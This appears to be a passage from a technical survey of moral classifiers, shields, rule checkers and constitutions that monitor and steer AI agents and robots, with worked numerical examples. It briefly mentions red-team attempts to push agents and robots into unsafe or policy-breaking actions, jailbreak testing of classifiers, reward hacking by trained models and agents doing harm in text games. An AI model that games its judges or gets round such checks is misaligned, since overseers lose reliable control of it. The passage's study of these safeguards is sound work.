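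The builder also has no list of norms to inspect. Arkin's governor can report which prohibition stopped a strike, but a score of 0.63 doesn't show which feature of the action raised it. Mujtaba and colleagues' separate classifiers partly solve this, because the module can report that the "stealing" classifier flagged the action, but the definition of stealing is still only implicit in the training examples.

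The guarantee for the water tank's shield holds up to a known inflow, but a classifier has no such stated limit. Its test score applies to descriptions like those in the test, and nothing in the model shows when a description is too different for the score to apply. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave their well-being model the string "jdkfjlsd", it returned a score for how pleasant that would be, because they had not given it any way to decline.

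## Using a moral classifier to steer an agent

A moral classifier only produces a score, so a builder also needs a rule that turns the score into a change in the agent's behaviour. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks and colleagues used the deduction of 10 described in the first section. Before each move in a text adventure game, their conscience module scores every command the agent is considering and applies the deduction to those above a threshold:

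Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10, if score(a) > threshold

Here a is the command and c is the text the agent has in front of it. All other commands keep their value.

### One choice with numbers

The agent, called CALM, has two parts. A language model proposes a list of commands, and a second network estimates the value Q of each. The agent then picks one at random, with chances proportional to e<sup>Q</sup>, so a slightly higher value makes a command much more likely. With the study's threshold of 0.39 and invented values and scores, one choice might look like this:

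| Command | Value | Chance without the module | Classifier's score | Value with the module | Chance with the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break window | 3 | 67% | 0.80 | −7 | 0.01% |
| Take lamp | 2 | 24% | 0.20 | 2 | 73% |
| Go north | 1 | 9% | 0.05 | 1 | 27% |

The agent now almost never breaks the window. It still prefers the lamp to the exit, because the module doesn't change the values of unflagged commands.

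To set the threshold, the researchers followed a human expert's route through each game and had the agent's language model propose 100 commands at every step. They used the games' labels to identify the acceptable commands, then chose the threshold at which the classifier would flag 10% of them. To use this method, a builder must first label a sample of the agent's own proposals.

### Games with labels in the source code

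The study used 25 games that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked 3,712 places where something morally significant happens. Because the labels are in the code, the game can report every labelled act, whichever route the agent takes.

Each wrong has a severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2, and trespassing or lying as 1. A failed attempt is rated one point lower than the completed act, with a minimum of 1. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one playthrough. A label means only that an act is bad in some respect, which other considerations might outweigh. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenes, they always agreed on the type of act and agreed on its severity 95% of the time.

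The games' scoring is a poor guide to conduct. On the expert routes, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. In one scene the player gains points by killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and in another torture carries the same penalty as ruffling some leaves.

Agents of that time got stuck early, so the researchers also started them 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along the expert route. With these extra starting points, CALM came across more than three times as many different labelled events. The researchers ran 125 experiments for each method, one for each combination of game and starting point, and most agents could take up to 100 actions per playthrough.

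### What the conscience module achieved

| Player | Immorality | Share of the game completed | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.9% | 3.12 |
| CALM without the module | 3.13 | 3.7% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the module | 1.90 | 3.6% | 0.52 |
| CALM with an oracle | 0.13 | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The study's tables show that the module reduced immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and left completion almost unchanged. In the text, Hendrycks and colleagues give the reduction as 64%, probably because they divided the difference by the smaller number, which gives about 65%. They also describe a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34% when it is 26%, which fits the same mistake. They report lower immorality in 23 of the 25 games, but the tables show it in 22.

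Two games account for about half of the improvement. The score fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, the average fell by about a quarter, from 2.53 to 1.88. That is still useful, but a builder shouldn't expect the overall 39% reduction in a typical game.

The result on completion is weaker evidence than it looks, because no agent completed more than a few per cent of the games on average. For agents this weak, the module mostly prevented wrongdoing that earned no reward. The expert routes avoid most unnecessary wrongdoing but still score 14.12 for immorality, so finishing a game seems to require some wrongdoing. The module might therefore stop a more skilled agent from progressing once it reaches the parts of a game that require it.

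The agents earned most of their points early in a playthrough, while their immorality kept rising at a nearly constant rate. Stopping an agent sooner therefore prevents harm while giving up relatively few points. However, the module did better than early stopping alone, whatever the limit on actions. It also reduced wrongdoing from the start of training, so the agent did not have to commit a wrong to learn to avoid it.

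### A perfect judge

The oracle row of the table applies the same deduction of 10 but uses the game's own labels instead of the classifier. Immorality falls by 96%, to 0.13, and completion barely changes. Steering the agent this way therefore works, and most of the harm that remains with the classifier comes from its errors. The little that remains with the oracle comes from situations in which the agent had no acceptable command to choose.

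The oracle has two advantages over the classifier. Its verdicts are always right, and they reflect each proposed command's immediate effect, because the oracle tries the command in the game and checks which label comes up. The classifier receives only the command, with "I" in front of it.

In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, for example, a guard takes off his sunglasses and reveals that he is blind. The agent then types "get glasses", which the game labels as attempted theft, and "go west", which takes it into a part of the circus closed to visitors. The classifier has to judge the sentences "I get glasses." and "I go west." No classifier could reliably flag them without also flagging many innocent commands. Some of the gap between 1.90 and 0.13 is therefore a failure of labelling that better moral judgement would not fix, but the study's results don't show how much.

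The classifier was not very good even apart from this. On the proposals from the expert routes, it scored a wrong command higher than an acceptable one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Softer deductions, pleasantness and penalties

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried other ways of connecting a judge to the agent:

| Method | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
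| Deduct 10 above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Deduct 10 times the score | 2.42 | 3.1% |
| Deduct 10 if the result seems unpleasant | 2.44 | 4.0% |
| Penalty of 0.5 on the reward | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Penalty of 0.5 on the reward, with an oracle | 1.26 | 3.6% |

A threshold works better than deducting 10 times the score because it discards small and mostly meaningless differences between harmless commands. In the example with the window, the deduction would be 2 for taking the lamp and 0.5 for going north. Going north would then have the higher value, even though taking the lamp is harmless. The deduction does avoid having to choose a threshold, and it seems fairer because a more doubtful command loses more.

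The third method replaces the classifier with a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. This model was worse at identifying wrongs in general, but agents that used it committed slightly fewer of the most serious ones. Their average score for these acts, rated severity 3, was 0.040, compared with 0.054 for agents using the standard module. Both groups rarely committed such acts, so the difference is based on few events.

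When both methods used the oracle, a penalty on the reward left almost ten times as much immorality as the direct deduction. Neufeld's *Pac-Man* agents had also committed many more violations under penalties alone than with the supervisor switched on. The oracle comparison is somewhat unfair to penalties, because the penalty was 0.5 and the deduction was 10. A larger penalty might have worked better.

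### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023 Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and others released a larger test called MACHIAVELLI. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player picks from a list of choices instead of typing commands. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and deception. They also record how much power the player gains and how much the player reduces other characters' well-being.

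The benchmark came with its own artificial conscience, which Mujtaba and colleagues later used to train agents for comparison. Like the Jiminy Cricket module, it subtracts a fixed amount from an action's value whenever a score passes a threshold, but it differs in three ways. Its classifier takes the scene as well as the action as input, so it may recognise a theft from a blind man. It produces separate scores for immorality, power and harm to others. Its deductions during training are only 1 or 2, so the agent may still choose a wrong action if the reward is high enough.

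Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to steer an agent that somebody had already trained, because retraining takes hours for each game. Their method, published in November 2025, leaves the agent as it is and mixes its choices with those of the classifiers:

π(a) = (1 − α) P<sub>agent</sub>(a) + α P<sub>classifier</sub>(a)

π(a) is the final probability of choosing action a. P<sub>agent</sub> comes from the agent's action values, in the same way as for CALM. P<sub>classifier</sub> is highest for the actions that look least like the kind of wrongdoing the builder wants to avoid. The mixing weight α runs from 0, which gives the agent full control, to 1, which gives it to the classifier.

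Consider an agent that meets a guard and a classifier that detects killing. With invented but plausible numbers, the mixture comes out like this:

| Choice | Agent alone (α = 0) | Half mixing (α = 0.5) | α = 0.8 | Classifier alone (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 80% | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Lie to the guard | 15% | 32.5% | 43% | 50% |
| Turn back | 5% | 27.5% | 41% | 50% |

Half mixing can at most halve the chance of a killing, however certain the classifier is. Using the classifier alone rules killing out, but the agent picks at random between lying and turning back, because the classifier has no information about which choice helps to finish the game. A module that removed the killing and kept the agent's preferences between the other two would make the agent lie 75% of the time and turn back 25%. This would preserve more of what the agent has learned, but a classifier that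 raises many false alarms would also remove many good choices.

### Points and violations

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the agents on ten games with a wide range of violations. In the table below, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The last column divides violations by points, similar to how Hendrycks and colleagues divided immorality by completion.

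| Agent | Points | Violations | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29.7 | 162 | 5.5 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 3.8 |
| Mixing weight of 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 5.5 |
| Half mixing | 15.6 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 | 8.0 |
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 6.3 |

Training with a conscience removed about a third of the plain agent's violations and lowered its score by only 2 points. Mixing with a weight of 0.2 reduced violations to the same level but lowered the score by more than 10 points. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces better-behaved agents than training with a conscience. That is true of the violation scores at higher weights, but training with a conscience gives a clearly better combination of points and violations.

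When the classifier has full control, the agent earns no more points than one that picks actions at random, as the guard example suggests. It commits about 5% fewer violations than the random agent. A builder who could accept such a low score would have little need for a trained agent. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested a small language model instructed to be a good and moral person. Without any classifiers, it scored 12.4 points and committed 97 violations, about the same as the agent under full classifier control.

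A low total of violations is a sensible aim, as well as a low ratio of violations to points, because the victims of a violation gain nothing from the agent's points. But totals add up over a whole playthrough, so an agent whose story ends early will tend to have fewer violations and fewer points.

This oracle is also not comparable with the one in the Jiminy Cricket study, which corrected an agent that was still trying to win. This one chooses actions only to minimise one kind of violation, so it scores 13.1 points even with perfect verdicts. Its low score doesn't show that an agent must give up so many points to behave well.

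### Avoiding one kind of wrong

The case for mixing is stronger when the builder cares mainly about one kind of violation. Each agent in the experiment avoids a single kind, and the totals in the table are averages over all of these agents. The results for the kind that each agent was steered away from are much better:

| Violation | Plain agent | Trained with a conscience | Half mixing | Classifier alone |
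|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 |

These figures come from different agents, so no single agent had both a killing score of 50 and a deception score of 65. Scores also varied widely between games, with the plain agent's killing score averaging 162 with a standard deviation of 190. The improvements in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. Still, a builder can choose the target and strength of the steering after the agent is trained, which a conscience built in during training doesn't allow.

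Steering an agent away from one wrong can push it towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm usually fell together, but that killing tended to go down as deception and spying went up. They think the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. Similarly, in the guard example, the killing classifier does not flag lying, so the chance of lying rises from 15% to 50%.

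Most people would consider that an improvement, but the number of violations would stay the same, since one lie replaces one killing. On the Jiminy Cricket scale, the severity would fall from 3 to 1.

Adding a deception classifier seems the obvious remedy, but the formula gives a surprising result. With several classifiers, P<sub>classifier</sub> is the average of their separate preferences. The deception classifier has no objection to killing the guard, so it divides its probability equally between killing and turning back. Averaged with the killing classifier, this gives:

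| Choice | Killing classifier | Deception classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Lie to the guard | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Turn back | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The chance of a killing has risen from zero to 25% because the builder also asked for less lying. The shields of Corsi and colleagues avoid this by allowing only actions that every shield permits, which here would leave only turning back. When every choice breaks some norm, the builder must also rank or weight the norms. Mujtaba and colleagues weighted all kinds of violation equally and left priorities among them to future work. In their tests with two kinds at once, half mixing averaged 14.1 points and 97 violations.

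### Newer agents and judges

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, returned to the 25 Infocom games with language models of that year. They used the same harm labels but attached no conscience module. The instructions told each model to finish the game and did not mention conduct. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with or without the official hint booklets:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
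|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |

These agents are far more capable than CALM. With hints, GPT-5 finished five of the games. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021, because the runs are longer, progress is defined differently and the models can return to an earlier position. As a rough guide, GPT-5's harm score of 17.2 is about 3.4 per 100 steps, while CALM scored 3.5 in playthroughs of up to 100 actions from the same starting point. Greater skill at the games did not obviously make the agents less harmful per step.

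Grok 4 and o3 made nearly the same progress, but Grok 4 did much more harm. So at this level of skill, much of the harm is unnecessary, and a conscience module might remove it without reducing the agent's progress. A step limit would also help. When Phan and colleagues extended the no-hint runs to 800 steps, GPT-5's progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%, while its harm rose from 17.2 to 26.2.

Both sets of games are now part of general safety testing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests were two of the six tests in the centre's Risk Index for leading models in late 2025. The index ranks the models themselves, so it doesn't measure how well a separate checking module would work.

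Some recent work does add a check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) subtracts a penalty based on several judges' concerns from each action's score. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after an acceptable action, so the builder chooses a target violation rate instead of a fixed weight. On MACHIAVELLI, the paper reports substantially fewer violations with the reward preserved, and violation rates close to the chosen targets. The method needs feedback after each action on whether it was a violation, which is easy to get in a labelled game but harder elsewhere.

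The judge, the weak part in 2021, has also improved. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a newer judge model on MACHIAVELLI choices by asking it how bad each option was and comparing the answers. This approach scored between 84% and 92%, compared with 72.5% for the 2021 classifier on the same measure but different games. Its accuracy was lower on games held out from the main test. The benchmark's own labels also limit how high any judge can score, and the order of the options affected the verdicts.

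## Combining written rules with trained models

In a conscience module, a trained model makes the whole decision. Engineers can also use written norms and train a model for only part of the work. For the hospital robot, a model might estimate whether the door ahead leads to the isolation ward, while a written rule determines whether the robot may go in. A model might instead turn the hospital's infection-control manual into rules that a program can check, or read the manual itself and judge each action against it. If nobody has written the rules down, a program can try to infer them from past decisions. Engineers can prove different things about the system depending on which of these jobs the model does.

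### A model labels the situation and logic gives the verdict

Arkin's governor reduces each degree of certainty to a yes or no, whereas probabilistic logic shields use the numerical value. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), Yang, Marra and colleagues train neural networks to estimate how likely each relevant fact is to be true. A logic program then combines these estimates with written rules to calculate how likely each action is to be safe.

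In their example, a car's sensors report an 80% chance of an obstacle in front, 20% on the left and 50% on the right. One rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then adjusts how often the agent takes each action:

new probability = old probability × safety of the action / average safety of all actions

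To complete the example, suppose that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking or doing nothing never does:

| Action | Agent's own probability | Chance that the action is safe | Probability with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 27% |
| Turn right | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Turn left | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 19% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 19% |

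The car's overall chance of staying safe rises from 52% to 68%. That is still poor, because the car accelerates more than a quarter of the time when it could brake. Yang and colleagues rely on training to raise the chance further. The shield calculates the safety of every available action, so the agent can learn that accelerating is dangerous here without trying it.

The shield provably never makes the agent less safe in any situation. "Safe" here means safe according to the rules and the networks' estimates, so a confident but wrong estimate directly affects the verdict. Unlike the proof for the water tank's shield, this one doesn't guarantee that the agent will never break a rule, so a builder has to measure how many violations remain.

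Yang and colleagues tested the probabilistic shield in three games, with two versions of each. The agent had to collect stars among stationary fires, collect them among moving fires, or keep a racing car off the grass. Their sensor networks were right more than 99% of the time. During training, agents with the probabilistic shield committed 51% fewer violations than agents with no shield, and scored slightly higher. They also committed 25% fewer violations than agents whose shield rounded each estimate to yes or no and rejected unsafe actions.

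With perfect sensors, the advantage over the rejecting shield was almost the same, at 26%, so better handling of uncertain estimates can't be the main reason for it. The way the agent learns through the shield probably matters more. In the racing game, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, which detected the grass but not the car's momentum.

A shield that looks further ahead could account for momentum, but the evaluation time rises steeply. In the game with moving fires, checking three steps instead of one reduced violations by about 30% but raised the evaluation time from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Checking four steps took 27 seconds.

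In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid this calculation by training another model to predict whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will stay safe. Checking single steps would not reveal that ten steps, each 95% safe, make a manoeuvre that is only about 60% safe. In a simulated town with pedestrians on the shortest route during school hours, this shield reduced violations during training by 87% compared with an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield. When the prediction model was trained beforehand, there were almost no violations.

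These tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they did not test the effect of labelling errors. The logic program still calculates the safety of each step exactly from its inputs, but looking further ahead means relying on a learned estimate of the manoeuvre's safety.

### A model turns policies into rules

Before a program can check whether an agent follows a company's policies, someone has to translate them into conditions the program can evaluate. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested whether a language model could do this as well as people. Each rule in their system names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm.

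They wrote one set of rules by hand and had OpenAI's o1 write another:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that writes and runs code | Caught over 90% of risky code | Caught 87% |
| Simulated household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Stopped 96% or 71% |
| Self-driving car | Kept to the law in 8 of 8 scenarios | Kept to the law in 5 of 8 |

The household robot has two figures because Wang and colleagues treat both as the share of hazards caught. Elsewhere they call the 96% "precision", which would mean that 96% of the blocked tasks were really hazardous. If so, o1's rules missed 29% of the hazards.

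The model's rules were often too broad or too narrow. When asked to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. The hand-written rule checked what the robot was about to pour onto, and it stopped 96 dangerous tasks. When o1 wrote rules to protect sensitive files, they tended to cover only the files named in its examples. A person who reads the rules will notice a ban on all pouring much more easily than a missing file.

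When a rule's event occurs and its condition is true, the response always follows, and the check takes only a few milliseconds. But somebody has to write the condition, such as a list of objects that may safely get wet, and the list can be wrong. The household robot also completed slightly fewer safe tasks with the hand-written rules, 54% compared with 59%.

Language models do more of the work in the system that Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, built for agents that use websites. The preparation has four steps:

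1. GPT-4o splits a policy document into separate policies, each with its definitions and scope.
2. It translates each policy into temporal logic, using terms that can be true or false.
3. It rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the result.
4. A program groups the rules by the action they concern and learns a weight for each from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour.

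For instance, when the agent proposes to delete data, ShieldAgent fetches the rules about deletion. A language model plans how to find out whether each term in those rules is true, perhaps by searching the agent's history for the user's consent. A formal checker then determines which rules the deletion would break.

ShieldAgent's verdict depends on the rules' learned weights, so it can allow an action that breaks a rule. It calculates one probability for acting and another for not acting, and allows the action unless the first is too far below the second. Suppose that deleting the data would break one rule and leaving it alone would break none. If the rule has a weight of 2, the probabilities are 12% for deleting and 88% for not deleting, a gap of 76 percentage points. If the weight is 0.2, they are 45% and 55%, a gap of 10 points. With a tolerance of 20 points, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion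 when the weight is 2 and allows it when the weight is 0.2.

Chen and colleagues added the weights because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. This is sensible, but it means the formal check guarantees only which rules an action breaks, given the values of the terms, and the verdict can still be wrong.

To measure it, they collected about 3,000 records of agents at work on six websites, deliberately provoked some of the agents into breaking policies, and had people review the labels. They compared ShieldAgent with three other checks. One gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked for a verdict, and another asked it about each rule in turn. The third was *GuardAgent* (2024), in which a language model turns a user's safety requests into code that checks the agent. These are averages over the two kinds of provocation they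 used:

| Check | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy at once | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

Asking about one rule at a time finds many more of the broken rules, but each extra question adds a chance of a false alarm. ShieldAgent finds more broken rules than this method and raises fewer false alarms. A half-minute delay may be acceptable for an agent that fills in forms, but not for a robot at a junction.

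The results were less impressive when Chen and colleagues attached the checks to a working agent. Without a check, an average of 45% of the agent's completed tasks followed the policies, compared with 54% with GuardAgent and 64% with ShieldAgent. More than a third of the tasks completed with ShieldAgent still broke a policy, even though it had judged 91% of the recorded cases correctly. A long task probably gives the check many chances to miss something, and the agent also has to respond properly to the check's feedback.

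A robot's surroundings change, so a rule translated in advance may not fit them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model applies general rules, such as "do not harm humans", to a current map of the robot's surroundings. The model writes constraints that name actual places, such as "the robot must not drive to region 1", and a formal check compares the robot's plan with them. The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's instructions, so it is harder for a malicious user to influence.

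The RoboGuard system was tested against deliberate attempts to make a robot behave dangerously. The robot carried out 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and under 2.5% with it. RoboGuard did not reduce the robot's performance on safe plans.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever the robot had planned. They acknowledge that safety depends on whether the constraints match what the designer meant. If the model misses a person standing in region 1, the robot can drive there without violating any constraint. They also write that RoboGuard keeps as much of a rejected plan as it safely can, but the published algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the safety constraints. Those constraints do not tell the robot how to finish its task.

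### A model judges against a written constitution

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model receives along with each case. The model interprets the rules, so nobody has to translate them into logic. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of constitutions at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, is separate from DARPA's programme of the same name.

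In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives an image of a kitchen and text describing the robot as a chef with a customer waiting. The proposed instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. When asked whether this violates the constitution, the model answers that it does, cites a rule about fire hazards and suggests turning off the stove first.

The researchers generated most of their rules automatically. They took ordinary photographs from robots and had a model propose a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, which an image generator inserted. The model wrote instructions that would be harmful in the new scene, and rules against them. To amend a rule, the model looked for a situation where the rule gave a bad result and revised the wording. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would prevent a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version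 requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with people's, once under ordinary conditions and once after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still following the constitution:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
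| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. Under ordinary conditions, a constitution improved agreement by about 5 percentage points at most, and a two-line constitution worked as well as one the length of a short novel. The comparison with no constitution is inexact, because in that case the model answered a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Long constitutions help mainly when the model's own values are unreliable, because a model with bad values would interpret "act like a good person" differently but would read "Do not leave the fenced area" in much the same way.

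A constitution of only six rules did best on questions based on hospital injury reports. It raised Gemini's agreement with human labels from 89.7% to 94.7%, or about eight more correct verdicts on the 163 labelled questions.

These scores combine misses and false alarms. In a live demonstration over video, the model correctly rejected using a knife on someone's hand and correctly allowed someone to cut a banana. Another time it rejected cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A formal rule always gives the same verdict for the same inputs, but here the model classifies items as fragile or not each time. No part of this design carries a guarantee. People can read and edit the constitution, and the model can name a rule for each verdict, though that rule may not be what produced the verdict.

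Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that approves or blocks each instruction to the robot's body. They did not build one, but they had a second model check seven dangerous driving commands. It caught five without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with the best constitutions. The test included no safe commands, so a module that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

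Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines this sort of judgement with separate low-level systems for physical dangers such as collisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes a newer version of the benchmark that includes videos and the physical limits of particular robots, such as an arm's maximum load of 10 kg. A model may have to estimate an object's weight, but ordinary code can compare that estimate with the 10 kg limit.

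*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers using a constitution, a document that defines harmful and permissible kinds of content. The developers use it to generate large numbers of training examples. The classifiers check a chatbot's conversations, so the action they can block is an answer. Because the classifiers don't use the constitution while they run, a developer who changes a line has to generate new examples and train again, with no guarantee that the classifiers will follow the new line.

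Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both the computation this kind of check needs and the number of refusals. Their classifiers judge each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless by itself. The first stage screens every exchange with a classifier that uses very little computation, because it reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing. Anything it flags goes to a second stage that is more accurate but uses more computation. The first stage can raise many false alarms, since a flag only leads to a second check. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of exchanges went on to the second stage.

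The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, some of it perhaps rightly, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. It used less than a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to obtain information about weapons, no tester found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is strong evidence for a trained classifier, but it comes from testing, and a method that worked on only some of the questions would not have counted against the system.

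### Rules learned from cases

The arguments that Alcaraz used to supervise the taxi had to be written by hand, as did the specification of which argument defeats which. He also designed a program that extracts both from records of past decisions. One of his sources was the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom an autonomous car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

The program describes each case by comparing the two groups. It records whether one group has more, fewer or equally many people, children or animals, and whether that group is crossing legally. The program starts with a graph that contains only the decision to spare the first group. It then adds links one at a time, such as one fact defeating another, and favours the graph that gets the fewest training cases wrong or, in a tie, the one with fewer links. To judge a new case, it keeps only the arguments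 whose facts are true and settles them by the same procedure as in the taxi example.

Suppose the car can spare either two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. Under Alcaraz's graph, the car spares the two. The graph's explanation is that the people spared were crossing legally and that both groups include the same number of children. The smaller number of people spared counts against this choice but does not defeat it.

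Alcaraz also tried graphs in which one argument can support another as well as attack it. The resulting graph leads to the same choice, but its explanation includes only the legal crossing. Both graphs matched people's decisions in 98.4% of test cases. The dataset has only 200 cases, so if he held back 30% for testing, as he did with his other datasets, 98.4% is about one error in 60 cases.

The two graphs nevertheless contain different norms. In the second graph, nothing can outweigh whether the people spared were crossing legally, while in the first, the number of children can still matter. Two cars with these graphs might therefore choose differently when many children are crossing illegally. A builder has no reason to prefer either graph based on the test scores, but can read both and decide which norm is acceptable.

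Each graph gives exactly one verdict for a given set of facts, and the same graph provides the explanation. Only the match with people's decisions has a measured error rate. On six other datasets, mostly medical diagnosis and classification tasks, Alcaraz's basic method averaged 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for a standard classifier. Its lead came entirely from one set of heart disease records, and on the other five datasets it averaged about 2 points lower than the classifier.

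## How hand-coded checks and trained classifiers fail

Researchers have seldom tested written rules and trained judges on the same task. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, did so for software agents that run commands on computers and cloud services. On 630 actions of a familiar kind, Yang's hand-written rules were right 95.4% of the time. On a second collection, mostly attacks that resemble ordinary work, the rules scored 48%, while four language models scored 84–85%.

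The rules did badly when the wording of a command did not reveal its purpose. A command that deletes every file on a computer is dangerous wherever it appears, but a command that copies a database table could be a backup or a theft, depending on where the copy goes. Yang wrote more rules for cloud services, which raised overall accuracy to 56% but left the score for database actions at 29%. Yang concludes that no number of rules could separate such cases, which is true if the rules read only the command. If another component supplied a list of the company's servers, a rule could often tell a backup from a theft.

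In an earlier version of the system, having a language model judge every action lowered accuracy to 88% and raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9%. The highest accuracy on the 630 actions, 98.3%, came from applying the rules first and letting a model intervene only when it was confident. This approach reduced misses from 6.1% to 0.9% without adding false alarms.

A builder also needs to know why a check fails, because some causes are harder to notice or fix than others.

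### Norms that nobody wrote or labelled

In the test world of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy that lacked one rule gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible situations. Whether anyone notices a missing rule depends on what the check does by default. Arkin's governor blocks firing unless a rule requires it, so a missing obligation leads to a blocked shot that an operator can question. Most other checks allow whatever no rule forbids, so the gap stays hidden until something goes wrong. Once found, it is usually easy to fix, because someone can add the rule and test it against the others.

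A classifier can recognise wrongs that nobody listed, but its training data can have gaps too. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers for only the ten most common kinds of violation in the MACHIAVELLI games, leaving out vandalism, broken promises and "other". Closing that gap takes labelled examples and another round of training. Rare wrongs provide few examples, and Mujtaba and colleagues think this is why their steering worked less well for killing and unfairness.

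A better judge does not make up for incomplete instructions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to answer medical and science questions, with another model awarding points from a checklist. Even with a strong judge, training improved the answers only by the checklist's criteria, and judges working without the checklist preferred the answers from before training. The new answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklists mostly gave points for including content.

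### Wrong facts and unfamiliar situations

If a camera mistakes a ward door for a cupboard, a written rule about the ward will not apply, and nobody will notice at the time. Afterwards, an engineer can find the wrong fact in the log and improve the camera without changing the rule. A moral classifier's log contains only a description and a score. If "I open the cupboard" scored 0.05, the classifier worked correctly and the description was wrong. But if the description was correctly logged as "I open the ward door" and still scored 0.05, the engineer can't easily tell whether the classifier misinterpreted the sentence or rated the act itself as harmless.

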